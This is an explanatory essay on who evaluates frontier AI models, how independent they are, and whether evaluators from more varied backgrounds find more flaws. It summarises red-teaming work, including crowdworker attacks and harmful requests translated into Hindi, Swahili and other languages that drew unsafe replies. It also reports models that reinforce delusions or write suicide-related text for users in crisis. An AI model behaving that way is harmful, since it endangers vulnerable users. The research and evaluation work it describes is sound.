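# Diversity of backgrounds among AI risk evaluators, and the barriers to taking part in frontier evaluations

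## What frontier evaluations are and who takes part in them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A frontier evaluation is a test of such a model, or of the practices around it, to find out what risks the model poses. An evaluator might check whether the model can help a beginner make a virus, how it answers a person who is thinking about suicide, or whether its developer, the company that built it, would notice if it misbehaved on the company's own computers. The best-known developers are Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

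Most people who run these tests are technical AI researchers, and many work for a developer or know people who do. Critics, including some evaluators, suspect that people from other disciplines and countries, or with different things at stake, would notice risks that the present group misses. Whether they would, and what keeps them out, are empirical questions.

### A test of a dangerous capability and a test of a social harm

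Some evaluations test for dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do, or help a person do, that could cause deaths on a large scale. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants received no instruction beyond safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chatbots. The researchers told them the goal of each task, such as keeping human cells healthy through three successive transfers, but left them to work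 out the method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the core sequence of three tasks, so the main comparison showed no benefit from AI. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could plausibly explain that gap. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range (0.74 to 2.62) includes no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. These results are for models from mid-2025, and newer ones may well help more.

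*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for biology problems solved at a computer, where beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. An evaluator who knew machine learning but no bench biology might well have stopped there. To get the laboratory result, a team needs people who know which manual steps beginners get wrong, what counts as a healthy cell culture, and how to keep 153 novices safe around biological material. It also needs a statistician, because with only nine successes in the whole trial, the headline comparison leaves many possibilities open.

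Testing for a social harm involves different people, such as clinicians. On 31 August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, published an evaluation of how models respond to users in a mental health crisis. Its researchers wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and ran more than 50,000 conversations between them and 77 variants of models from eight developers. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped define and check those behaviours. Clinicians already understand well how half of the behaviours affect people in crisis, while the effects of the rest, which the team identified during the project, are less well understood.

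The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The models still had trouble when the user's distress took the form of a practical task, such as writing a short story about suicide or a farewell note to the family. Axios, in *Study* (2026), reported that a model may now urge the user to seek support and supply the worrying text in the same reply. An engineer can build the simulator and the judges, but a clinician has to decide whether that mixed reply counts as a success or a failure. The team also needed to know how people in distress actually write to chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and passed on anonymised patterns, which Transluce used to make the simulated users more realistic.

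Risks like these are socio-technical, meaning that they arise from the technology together with the people, institutions and settings in which it operates. IBM's catalogue of AI risks, the AI Risk Atlas, lists a narrow set of testers as a governance risk in its own right, under the title *Lack of testing diversity risk for AI*. In a few lines, and without a supporting study, IBM argues that an organisation without varied and relevant experience may fail to identify some risks, and so never test for them.

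### The groups that evaluate

Developers' own teams run the main risk assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as an addition for use "where appropriate". Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, has complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Outside organisations do sometimes write the tests. For the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the model's developer ran virology tests written by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, but it still wrote up the scores itself.

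Developers also bring in specialists for particular projects. Often these specialists do red teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it behave badly. They can also help write tests. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), for example, presents a set of mental health conversations that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. These specialists may know far more about the subject than anyone on the developer's staff, but they work on the developer's project.

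A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that evaluates its models, usually by agreement with it. METR, a nonprofit, is probably the most prominent in 2026. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and consultancies such as Accenture have come in too. The agreement matters, because through it the developer settles what the evaluator may see and when. Transluce got permission to study how the programming interface that most evaluators test differs from the app that most people use, and it published a template of the contracts. Others have had less. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), explains that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, itself a third-party evaluator, objects that some of the worst problems can arise earlier, while the developer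 is already using the model internally. It adds that many risks depend on the developer's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. (Apollo wants more access for evaluators like itself, so it has a stake in this argument, though the point about timing stands either way.)

Governments have set up their own institutes. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is the only African member. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of AI, so the institutes see themselves as working alongside private evaluators.

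Independent researchers test models without any agreement with the developer beyond its ordinary terms of use, and they can still learn a good deal. For *Can AI be your therapist?*, Medzerian (2026) interviewed Ruishan Liu of the University of Southern California, who asked 100 mental health experts to stress-test chatbots on real questions. A study like that needs experts and patience more than access to a developer's internal systems. However, an ordinary account doesn't let anyone check whether a company's monitoring works.

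The remaining group is affected communities, the people a harm would fall on. In Transluce's evaluation, they were represented only by simulated users and anonymised patterns of use, and clinicians defined which behaviours mattered. Transluce has a good reason to simulate users, because nobody in a real crisis then has to read a dangerous answer. But someone who has lived through psychosis may know things about a chatbot's replies that a clinician does not, and could help choose the behaviours without taking part in a live test.

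### Background, interests and independence

People who call for "more diverse evaluators" may want different things. Diversity of background is variety in discipline, profession, life experience, language or country. Diversity of interests is variety in what evaluators stand to gain or lose, including who pays them and whom they answer to. Both describe a group, while independence depends on whether a particular developer can steer a particular evaluator's work, or reward or punish the evaluator for its findings. Ten evaluators could each be independent of OpenAI and still share the same training and blind spots.

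Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) both list expertise and independence separately. The second is an open letter about embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. Its minimum standard for independence is that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the two should have no other significant business with each other, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings. The letter lists "differing viewpoints and areas of expertise" as a separate condition.

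OpenAI's mental health benchmark drew on people with varied backgrounds, but it was not independent. Dozens of clinicians contributed to it, but OpenAI published the test, and its own models take it. The test may still be a good one, but the clinicians' involvement is little evidence of whether OpenAI would have published an embarrassing result.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. A competitor would have a strong reason to look hard for faults, but its reviewers would presumably be engineers with nearly the same background as the people who built the model, and would probably miss what those people missed. Rival developers would also fail the Forum's first condition, since a frontier company would own the evaluator. Some people following the debate doubt that such reviews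 will happen, given how fiercely the companies compete.

METR is the hardest case. Curi reported that it takes no funding from frontier developers, yet an Anthropic employee had recently left to join it, and critics in the White House and the industry regard evaluators of this kind as too close to the companies. In a polemical post, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and that the conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. The post quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre where some of those employees also sit. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people from the developers are well suited to judging what models can do. They may be well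 suited, but people who trained and worked together tend to become friends, so a narrow background can weaken evaluators' independence even when developers don't fund them.

### How the problem looked in 2023

In an early paper on the subject, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) listed the six third-party evaluators of such risks that they could find in September 2023. They did not claim that the list was complete. By societal-scale risks they meant risks to large social systems, such as finance or supply chains, or to nations and other large groups.

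| Organisation | What it evaluated | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | Self-proliferation, deception, other | Anthropic, OpenAI, Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Apollo Research | Deceptive alignment | Unknown |
| Palisade Research | Cyber-offence, self-proliferation, other | Unknown |
| RAND Corporation | Biological and cyber risks | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Scale AI | Factuality, reasoning, responsibility | Unknown |
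| Stanford Existential Risk Initiative | Situational awareness, deception | Unknown |

Self-proliferation is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help. A model shows deceptive alignment if it behaves well only to hide other goals. A model shows situational awareness if it can tell what it is and when someone is testing it. The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government team.

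Gruetzemacher and colleagues credited only one of the six, RAND, with a strong record of objective and robust research. The rest, they wrote, had strong ties to the companies whose systems they were evaluating. They worried that such ties might lead evaluators to give less weight to certain risks, such as the concentration of economic and political power. The example is apt because the developers could be the ones who end up with that power. They also thought that the evaluators working with developers looked only at extreme risks, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They described a hypothetical, badly balanced field in which half the organisations study deception and nobody studies concentrated power. Their table comes close to this, with deception listed as a topic for three of the six and concentrated power for none.

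Gruetzemacher and colleagues attributed the small number of evaluators to how companies granted access. OpenAI ran a public access programme for researchers, but outsiders could not tell how it chose whom to admit. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no such programme, and Google DeepMind researchers had suggested that developers were best placed to test their own models' capabilities. This favoured people who already had personal connections inside the companies, and their access presumably led to more connections, which would narrow the group further. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also wanted evaluators from more countries. They cited an analysis of 213 national AI strategies from 54 countries that found wide differences in which safety measures governments considered important, and they doubted that the public would trust an effort led only by an unrepresentative set of technical experts.

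The credibility of this claim depends partly on how far we trust the people who wrote it. They did not document the ties organisation by organisation, and for four of the six they did not know the partners. They were also arguing for a remedy, an international consortium of developers and evaluators. But one of them worked at Apollo Research, which is in the table, so some of the criticism applied to their own side. They also conceded that close ties may be hard to avoid when the work is difficult machine learning and the few people who can do it tend to know each other.

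The field has grown a lot since then. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter in September 2026, including the heads of evaluation companies and nonprofits, law and psychology professors, and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

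## Arguments and models for and against a varied set of evaluators

People who want a more varied set of evaluators tend to give one of three reasons: it would find more flaws, it would be harder for a single interest to sway, or the public would trust it more. A panel could do well on one of these and badly on the others. For instance, ten virologists from ten countries who all trained in the same laboratory might reassure the public but find few flaws that any one of them would have missed.

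### Finding more flaws

A varied set of evaluators will find more flaws only if models have flaws of different kinds, evaluators who are good at finding one kind are often poor at finding another, and people's backgrounds are related to which kinds they find. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of how background can matter. An assessor looking for leaks of commercially sensitive data needs to know the local data protection law. When a model may be repeating stereotypes about a group, members of that group are the best judges of which stereotypes do what harm. These examples are plausible, but only experiments can show how large the effect is.

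Some made-up numbers illustrate when variety helps. Suppose a model has two types of flaw. Type 1 could be ways of getting it to help with a cyberattack, and type 2 could be replies that harm a user in a mental health crisis. A security specialist finds 80% of the type-1 flaws but only 10% of the type-2 flaws. If two such specialists search independently, they both miss a type-1 flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so together they find 96% of that type. They both miss a type-2 flaw with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so together they find 19%.

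Suppose a clinician with the opposite skills, who finds 10% of type 1 flaws and 80% of type 2, replaces one of the two evaluators. The new pair misses a flaw of either type with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so they find 82% of each type.

| Pair | Type-1 flaws found | Type-2 flaws found | All flaws found, if the types are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two security specialists | 96% | 19% | 57.5% |
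| Security specialist and clinician | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The two specialists find more flaws than the mixed pair if type-2 flaws make up less than about 18% of the total. When that share is *q*, the specialists find 0.96 − 0.77*q* of all flaws, while the mixed pair finds 0.82 whatever the share. If some flaws are worse than others, *q* can stand for type 2's share of the total harm. A developer who believes that nearly all the danger comes from cyberattacks therefore has a sensible reason to hire a second security specialist.

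The developer's past findings are a poor guide to *q*. When the two types are equally common, only 16.5% of the flaws that the two specialists find are of type 2. If the developer took that for the true share, it would conclude that it didn't need a clinician, even though replacing one specialist with a clinician would raise the share of all flaws found from 57.5% to 82%.

The newcomer can be less skilled than the person they replace. An outsider might find 10% of type-1 flaws, like the clinician, but be much weaker than the clinician on type 2. With equal numbers of each type, this outsider is still a better second member than another specialist if they find at least about 26% of type-2 flaws. At that rate, the outsider working alone would find only 18% of all flaws, compared with the specialist's 45%, so ranking candidates by their individual scores would lead to rejecting the more useful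 one.

I assumed throughout that the two evaluators' findings are independent, which favors the similar pair, because people with the same training tend to try the same things. If the second specialist finds exactly what the first one found, the similar pair finds 80% of one type and 10% of the other, no better than one person. Overlap reduces the mixed pair's results much less, because even in the worst case they still find 80% of each type.

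Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for the security flaws they report, provide some real data. Netscape ran a forerunner in 1995, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), and many large technology companies now have one. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016; final version 2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of bugs in a given programme. The chance of finding another falls quickly, and a company can hardly raise its rewards fast enough to compensate. They recommend that programmes keep bringing in new people, who may see things that earlier researchers could not.

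This supports the idea that adding new evaluators helps more than getting extra hours from existing ones. It is weaker evidence for the value of varied backgrounds, since the newcomers are also security researchers. Some of the drop may also be due to reduced effort, because new programmes draw researchers away from older ones. Bug hunters can usually demonstrate that a bug is real, but it is harder to show that a chatbot's tactless answer is a real flaw.

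### Averaging estimates

Evaluators also make estimates, such as the percentage of beginners who could complete a laboratory task with a model's help. The usual argument for variety in making these estimates is an identity popularized by Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan. The squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members' estimates minus the variance of those estimates.

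Suppose three evaluators estimate 10, 20 and 45, and the truth is 30. Their average is 25, so the group's squared error is 5² = 25. The members' squared errors are 400, 100 and 225, which average 241.7. The variance of the estimates is 216.7, and 241.7 − 216.7 = 25, the group's squared error. The group is far more accurate than its typical member because two estimates are too low and one is too high.

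More variety doesn't necessarily mean less error, even though the identity subtracts the variance, because the variance can't change without changing at least one other term. If a fourth evaluator joins and estimates 100, the variance rises more than fivefold, to 1,217, but the average squared error rises even more, to 1,406, so the group's squared error goes from 25 to 189. The identity holds for every possible set of estimates, including very bad ones, so it can't be used to choose whom to add.

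A newcomer helps if their errors offset the group's. Suppose two candidates are each 20 points from the truth. Adding the one who estimates 50 lowers the group's squared error to 1.6, while adding the one who estimates 10, as an existing member does, raises it to 77. So the case for adding, for example, a laboratory biologist to a panel of machine learning researchers depends on whether biologists tend to err in the opposite direction from the researchers. That is an empirical question, which cannot be answered from the identity.

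In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that people with diverse tools can outperform people of high individual ability at both prediction and problem solving. A separate literature addresses the claim about problem solving.

### The Hong-Page theorem and its critics

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page compared a randomly chosen team with a team of the best individual performers and found that the random team did better. They summed up the result as "diversity trumps ability", and others have cited it in arguments about topics ranging from university admissions to democracy. If it applied to frontier evaluations, it would be a striking argument for opening them up.

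The main evidence is a simulation in which 2,000 points are arranged in a ring. Each point has a random value, and a higher value means a better solution. Each problem solver is a procedure defined by three step lengths, such as 3, 8 and 2. From its starting point, it checks the point three places ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries eight places, then two, and repeats the list until no step leads to a higher value. In a team, each member starts where the previous one stopped.

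*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated this on 1,000 random landscapes, with teams of nine and step lengths from 1 to 12. The random teams reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the teams of top performers, and won 97.6% of the time. The top performers lost because they used nearly the same step lengths as one another. On one landscape, all nine used both 4 and 12, so when one got stuck, the others could seldom get much higher.

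Hong and Page backed the simulation with a theorem. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, set out its four assumptions:

- The problem solvers are intelligent, in that they never move to a worse solution.
- The problem is difficult, so none of them finds the best solution from every starting point.
- They are diverse, so that at any solution short of the best, at least one of them can find an improvement.
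- One of them is the single best performer.

A large number *N* of problem solvers are drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. By the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers *N* and *N₁* such that a random team of *N₁* solvers does better than a team of the best *N₁* of the *N*.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that this theorem has almost no content. She imagined a pool of six problem solvers, one for each face of a die. A team chosen by 50 throws of the die almost certainly includes all six, who by assumption can always solve the problem together. The best 50 from 10,000 throws are almost certainly 50 copies of the single best performer, who by assumption sometimes fails. The first team does better because it includes everyone, while the second is one person copied 50 times. Employers cannot hire copies of the same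 person, so Thompson concluded that the theorem does not apply to hiring. She also found an error in the theorem, which can be fixed by adding a condition about ties.

Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists have long known that randomness can improve a search. When she built teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than a typical random team.

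Thompson's critics replied that Hong and Page's measure compares two lists position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although both contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams whose members covered as many different step lengths as possible, and these teams clearly beat the random ones. Singer had already defended the same interpretation in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*. Kuehn, in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, while granting that her discussion of randomisation was valuable. But Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, again finds serious flaws in the mathematics and insists that ability is indispensable.

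I think Thompson is right about the theorem and her critics are right about the simulation. The dispute over how to measure diversity also matters in practice, because a panel with members from many countries can look diverse on paper and still use the same methods in a different order.

The more damaging problem is that "ability" in the simulation is just luck. The landscapes are random, so doing well on one doesn't predict doing well on the next. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had related values. Skill then carried over from one problem to another, as it does for real experts, and past a certain smoothness the top performers narrowly beat the random teams. Random teams regained the lead when the range of possible step lengths was large, while making teams smaller helped the top performers. Reijula and Kuorikoski add that in the original setting,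 nearly half of the random teams included every possible step length, so they could try everything. They think that diversity probably does help groups solve problems, but that these models are poor evidence for it.

The mixed-team results in *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) are the most relevant to evaluators. A team with one expert and otherwise randomly chosen members did at least as well as an all-random team at every level of smoothness. When members took turns and skill carried over, the best teams were mostly experts, with one or two randomly chosen members.

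Testing a model for familiar cyber skills probably resembles the smoother landscapes, because experience with one model carries over to the next. Looking for social harms that nobody has catalogued may be closer to the random ones. But the simulated problem solvers all seek one best answer, whereas evaluators want to find as many separate flaws as they can. The simulated solvers also recognise a better answer as soon as one of them reaches it, whereas a clinician may have to persuade an engineer that a reply which recommends a helpline and then supplies a farewell note is a failure.

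### Guarding against shared interests

Suppose an evaluator who finds something embarrassing keeps quiet 30% of the time. If three evaluators find it and decide independently, all three stay quiet only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But if they stay quiet because they all rely on the same developer for access, the figure is still about 30%. Replacing one of them with someone who answers to a patients' charity, for example, lowers it to 9%.

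These numbers are also invented, but they show that the argument holds only if evaluators have different reasons for staying silent and at least one is free to publish. Diversity of background doesn't provide either condition. Having many evaluators also doesn't help much if companies can seek out lenient ones.

Derczynski and colleagues argue that an organisation assessing its own model has an inherent conflict of interest, which standard methods and openness about the process can reduce but not remove. They reason from how auditing works in general, so their argument isn't evidence of how often AI evaluators have softened a finding. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues raised the concern that evaluators close to the developers give too little weight to concentrated power. That concern is also reasonable but hard to measure.

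Different interests can also distort results in the other direction. A rival company gains from a bad report, and a campaigning group may raise more money from an alarming one. Even honest evaluators make mistakes. If each of ten evaluators has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a model, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. A varied set of evaluators therefore needs a way to check its members' findings, such as repeating their tests. The Frontier Model Forum says repetition often reveals coding mistakes in the original test, biased scoring, or results that depend on small changes in wording.

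### Earning public trust

The argument from trust assumes that people notice who does the testing and trust the results more when the testers are not all alike. Both claims about public opinion could be true even if a varied panel found nothing new, but the public would then be trusting the panel for a bad reason. A developer could exploit this by recruiting an impressive range of advisers and ignoring them. Trust should depend on what the evaluators can do, such as choose some of the tests and publish the results.

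A better argument for varied evaluators is that some questions in an evaluation are not technical. An evaluator can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice, but how much dangerous advice is too much depends on what people value and who bears the risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) considers how developers and governments should set risk thresholds, the levels of risk beyond which they should not go ahead. It strongly recommends involving experts from outside frontier AI, in fields such as human rights and environmental science.

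Their own draft, published in November 2024, covered only the misuse of dangerous capabilities. After a workshop with people from academia, industry, civil society and government, they expanded the final version to cover harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. This is a single case, and they also attribute the change to recent policy developments, including a new draft of the EU's Code of Practice, but the wider group did help to produce a longer list of risks.

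Raman and colleagues also want thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. Variety among evaluators is useful when deciding what to measure and how much risk to accept. Once that is settled, it is a problem if evaluators reach different answers because of their backgrounds.

### The case for testing in-house

In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that developers are best placed to test a model's capabilities, because they know the model and have full access to it. They gave other parties a larger role in testing how people use the model and how it affects society. The Frontier Model Forum took the related position in 2025 that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal processes but do not replace them. It sees outsiders as useful for checking the developer's work, testing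 the model with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks.

One reason for caution is that evaluation skills are scarce. A team that doesn't know how to get the best out of a model will underestimate it, and may declare a dangerous model safe. The Forum reports that few people have both this skill and deep knowledge of a subject such as biosecurity. But a biologist and a machine learning engineer can combine their skills, much as the mixed pair in the earlier example did. The shortage is also partly a result of who has had access to unreleased models, since it is hard to become good at testing them without ever seeing one. The Forum accepts that the field needs dedicated training.

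Security is a stronger objection. Some tests of dangerous capabilities use a version of the model with fewer safeguards, and each additional person with access to it might leak it or lose a password. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any, and then to get only the minimum they need. That seems right for a model that might help with a bioweapon, but it is much less convincing for a test of whether a model insults people in Swahili, which requires only an ordinary account. Limiting outsiders to what they need also has a drawback. If the developer decides what that is, outsiders will have trouble finding problems in places the developer never thought to look.

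Cost is another argument against a varied set of evaluators. Outside assessors take time to brief, and the Forum points out that repeating a full set of tests uses a lot of computing power. Money spent on a fifth perspective can't also pay for deeper work by the first. But the choice is often between a different evaluator and one more of the same kind, who also costs money. A released system will also face a variety of people whether or not the developer paid for varied testing, and the Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only then, "when diverse adversaries probe the system". Testing with varied people before release can find some of those attacks while the developer can still do something about them.

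The last objection, tokenism, comes from people who favour variety as well as from sceptics. A developer might invite a few people from under-represented groups, give them an afternoon and a fixed list of questions, and then advertise their involvement. This can be worse than inviting no one if it makes a narrow evaluation look broad. It can also burden participants, who may have to read abusive material or speak for an entire country. Derczynski and colleagues recommend planning for these psychological effects and giving marginalised people a say in how the assessment works. The number of participants is a less fair measure of their involvement than whether they chose any of the tests and whether the developer changed anything afterwards.

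The developers' case is convincing for the most sensitive capability tests, where even a varied team would have to be small. It doesn't justify letting developers choose the whole list of risks to test, because choosing risks takes different knowledge from running the tests.

### Whether automated testing makes varied people unnecessary

Programs now do much of the red teaming that people used to do, and recent studies have found that these programs uncover more vulnerabilities at lower cost on standard benchmarks. Some readers have concluded that human evaluators, varied or not, are becoming obsolete.

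Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. Every benchmark has a threat model, a list of the harms, attacks and settings it covers. A program can search that list more thoroughly than people can, but it won't detect harms missing from the list, because that usually takes familiarity with a place where they occur. Most standard benchmarks are in English and reflect American or British law and institutions, so Gaikwad expects the missing harms to cluster in other languages and countries.

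The note draws a parallel with cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by the security of its mathematics. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against bank cash machines and found that thieves had exploited badly built systems and careless procedures, and that hardly any of the fraud involved breaking the mathematics. Later researchers showed that an attacker could work out a secret key from how long a device took to run a calculation, or by making its hardware misfire. According to Gaikwad, these new kinds of attack came from people with backgrounds in areas the original community had ruled out of scope.

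The history doesn't fit this argument neatly. The three researchers who described the hardware attack, Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, widened the question, but they were theoretical computer scientists rather than outsiders to the field, and their method relied on mathematics. It may be enough for some experts to look at how people actually use a system.

The other parallel comes from medicine. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials. The rule was meant to protect them, but it meant researchers learned about doses and side effects mostly from men. A trial's results could be valid for its participants but of little use for treating anyone else. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, had a similar problem. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and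 a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients.

In both medical cases, the people left out were test subjects, not evaluators. The direct remedy was to test on more kinds of people, which a uniform team of researchers could have done. A more varied team might have thought of this sooner, but noticing a flaw does not help much if nobody has to act on it. Researchers had documented the oximeter problem by 2005, and little changed for years. Gaikwad makes a similar point about the drug trials, where improvement came through new rules and funding rather than goodwill.

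Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. It used 75 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark, machine-translated into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Another model judged whether each reply was safe. Llama gave no unsafe replies to the English requests and 35 to the 375 translated ones (9.3%). Of the translated requests, 24 of the 125 that included some background context got unsafe replies, compared with 11 of the 250 plainer ones.

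The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 375 requests are the same 75 in five languages, so they are not independent, but the significance test treats them as if they were. No Yoruba speaker checked the six replies behind the highest Yoruba figure. The model is also far smaller and older than a frontier model of late 2026.

More important, the experiment was nearly all automated. Programs translated the requests, answered them and judged the answers on a laptop in about two hours. Once somebody had decided to look beyond English, the software could find the failures without a native speaker. The experiment also tested only for harms already on the English list. So the result is good evidence that an English-only test misses failures, but it doesn't show that people from elsewhere would identify new kinds of harm. An independent researcher in Bengaluru did make the decision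 to look beyond English, which fits the argument, though a researcher in San Francisco could have had the same idea.

Developers might instead fix problems as they emerge after release. Gaikwad accepts that this works to some extent, and suggests that it may explain why the failure rate was far below the 79% that other researchers measured on GPT-4 in 2023, though the comparison is loose because the model and test were different. But this approach depends on problems being reported. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so the people who could fix a harm in rural Kenya may never hear about it.

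An automated judge's definition of harm can become outdated. Derczynski and colleagues mention filters that treated the word "toot" as profanity, which became a problem when users of the social network Mastodon adopted it as the name for a post. An outdated judge still produces confident scores, and assessors who see only the scores stop learning what the failures look like.

It is still unclear whether AI can add to the list of harms or only search it. Gaikwad's argument is about programs that work from a fixed list, but a developer can also ask a capable model what the list leaves out. The model's training data presumably includes a great deal about Kenyan politics and Indian slang, but less about harms that nobody has written down. Gaikwad writes that it would count against the argument if an automated attacker with only an English-centred list found local harms as often as evaluators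 who live in the places concerned. The Llama experiment did not test this because it had no human evaluators for comparison.

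## Experiments on whether evaluators' backgrounds change what they find

An evaluator's background could affect which harms they think to look for, how well they draw a harm out of a model, and whether they recognise it when it appears. The first two make up discovery, and the third is judging. Most experiments with human evaluators test judging, because researchers can simply show the same conversation to a hundred people and compare their verdicts. Very few have tested discovery, which requires giving people with different backgrounds the same model and task and comparing what each group finds.

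### An early exercise that could not test background

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) gathered 38,961 attacks on chatbots from 324 American crowdworkers. Anthropic released the collection that year, and it was far larger than the nearest earlier one. The researchers asked the workers to "make the AI behave badly" and mostly let them choose their own topics. About 50 people produced about 80% of the attacks, and some workers were consistently better than others at getting harmful replies.

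The researchers collected the attacks anonymously, so they couldn't connect the workers' backgrounds with the type or success of their attacks. Only 115 of the workers filled in a survey about themselves. Of these, 82% were white and none was under 25.

The crowd may have missed some types of attack. The models had trained partly on computer code, yet no worker tried to get harmful code out of them, and Ganguli and colleagues thought that more domain experts might have done so. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a type of attack that was absent from the crowd's data. But the staff presumably knew the models well and, unlike most of the crowdworkers, weren't paid by the task. Some crowdworkers used a template to produce near-identical attacks, which makes sense under that kind of pay. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

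People also disagreed about which attacks had worked. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations, and the researchers compared their ratings with the attackers' own. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. For questions about explosives or drugs, the researchers didn't know whether the workers had the expertise to tell a dangerous answer from a useless one.

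### Who calls a reply unsafe

Google researchers looked at this kind of disagreement more closely in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). They asked 123 Americans to rate the safety of all 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most rating projects.

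*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports on a conversation in which the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the White raters. A majority vote would have flagged the reply if only the Black raters had been on the panel, but not if only the White raters had.

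This example is more dramatic than the overall pattern. Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with others from the United States and India, giving 252 raters and 1,340 conversations in total. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations did. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White men to do so. The pool had only 24 raters in the East Asian category, including men, so the estimate for East Asian women depends on very few people. Homan and colleagues also found a strong effect of age, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction.

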